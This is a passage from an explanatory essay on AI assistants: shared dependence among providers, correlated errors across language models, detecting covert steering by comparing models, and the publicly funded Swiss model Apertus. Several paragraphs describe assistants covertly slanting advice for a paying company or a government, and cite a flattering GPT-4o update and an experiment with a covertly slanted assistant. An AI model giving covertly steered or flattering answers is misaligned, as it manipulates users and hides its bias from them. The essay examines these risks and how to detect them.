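Seven assistants may not give seven independent answers, because some use other companies' models. According to Momentic, Microsoft's Copilot uses OpenAI's models as well as its own, and Perplexity sends queries to other companies' models. Marciniak argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) that variety among products can hide dependence on the same clouds, chips and distribution platforms. For example, Anthropic rents computing power from Google, one of its main competitors.

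Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after accounting for whether the same company had made them.

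The 33% baseline probably makes the models look more alike than they are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people choose the same ones too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) roughly compares models with people. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters.

If the three models' errors are equally large, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error to

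(1 + 2 × 0.77) ÷ 3 = 0.85

of a single model's variance. With a correlation of 0.2, it would fall to 0.47. Asking three models therefore removes much less error than asking three people. The small businesses that treat agreement between tools as a sign of reliability may be putting too much trust in it.

Correlated errors are less of a problem when comparing models to detect steering by one provider. If unsteered models usually agree about sleeping pills, a model that a drug company has paid to influence should stand out. The comparison won't reveal steering if a government has given every provider the same order.

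American companies run six of the seven assistants in Momentic's figures, and those six received about 96% of the visits. The figures leave out several large Chinese assistants. In June 2026 the US government restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI within two weeks of each other, so an American who subscribed to both had little protection against the government. Comparing an American model's answers with DeepSeek's would help more, because the US and Chinese governments are unlikely to want the same answers.

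### Publicly run models

Switzerland has tried a different kind of provider. In September 2025 two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, an open-weight model in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They also published the training code and documented the data, which most developers of open-weight models don't do. Outsiders can therefore look for the source of a bias as well as its effects.

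A public university sells no ads and has no shareholders, but it depends on public money, so a future government could cut the funding or press the developers to favour its policies. Because Apertus is published openly, anyone who can run it can keep using the old version and compare it with the new one, which limits the damage. Everyone else still depends on a host, such as the telecoms company Swisscom.

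Apertus is also much weaker than the leading commercial models. At its release, the larger version performed roughly as well as Meta's Llama models from 2024. Researchers and companies can build on it, but few ChatGPT users would switch to it for better answers. *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, a registered experiment, randomly varies whether people choosing an assistant see a public-sector option, which could show how much quality they would give up for one.

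### What market data miss

People rarely leave a provider over something they don't know about. Almost everyone in Zou's survey worried about privacy, but whether they took steps to protect it depended on what they knew about a provider's practices, not how worried they were. If a provider slanted its advice about sleeping pills and nobody noticed, its market share would look like an honest provider's. Its share might even rise, because slanting answers can make them more pleasant, as OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o update suggested.

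If users only vaguely suspected covert steering, the effect on traffic would be nearly as hard to detect. In the eight-week experiment on basic income, users of the covertly slanted assistant were slightly less willing to keep using it. If covert steering drove away 1% of ChatGPT's web traffic, ChatGPT would lose about 60 million visits a month, but its monthly visits varied by 820 million for other reasons between July 2025 and October 2026.
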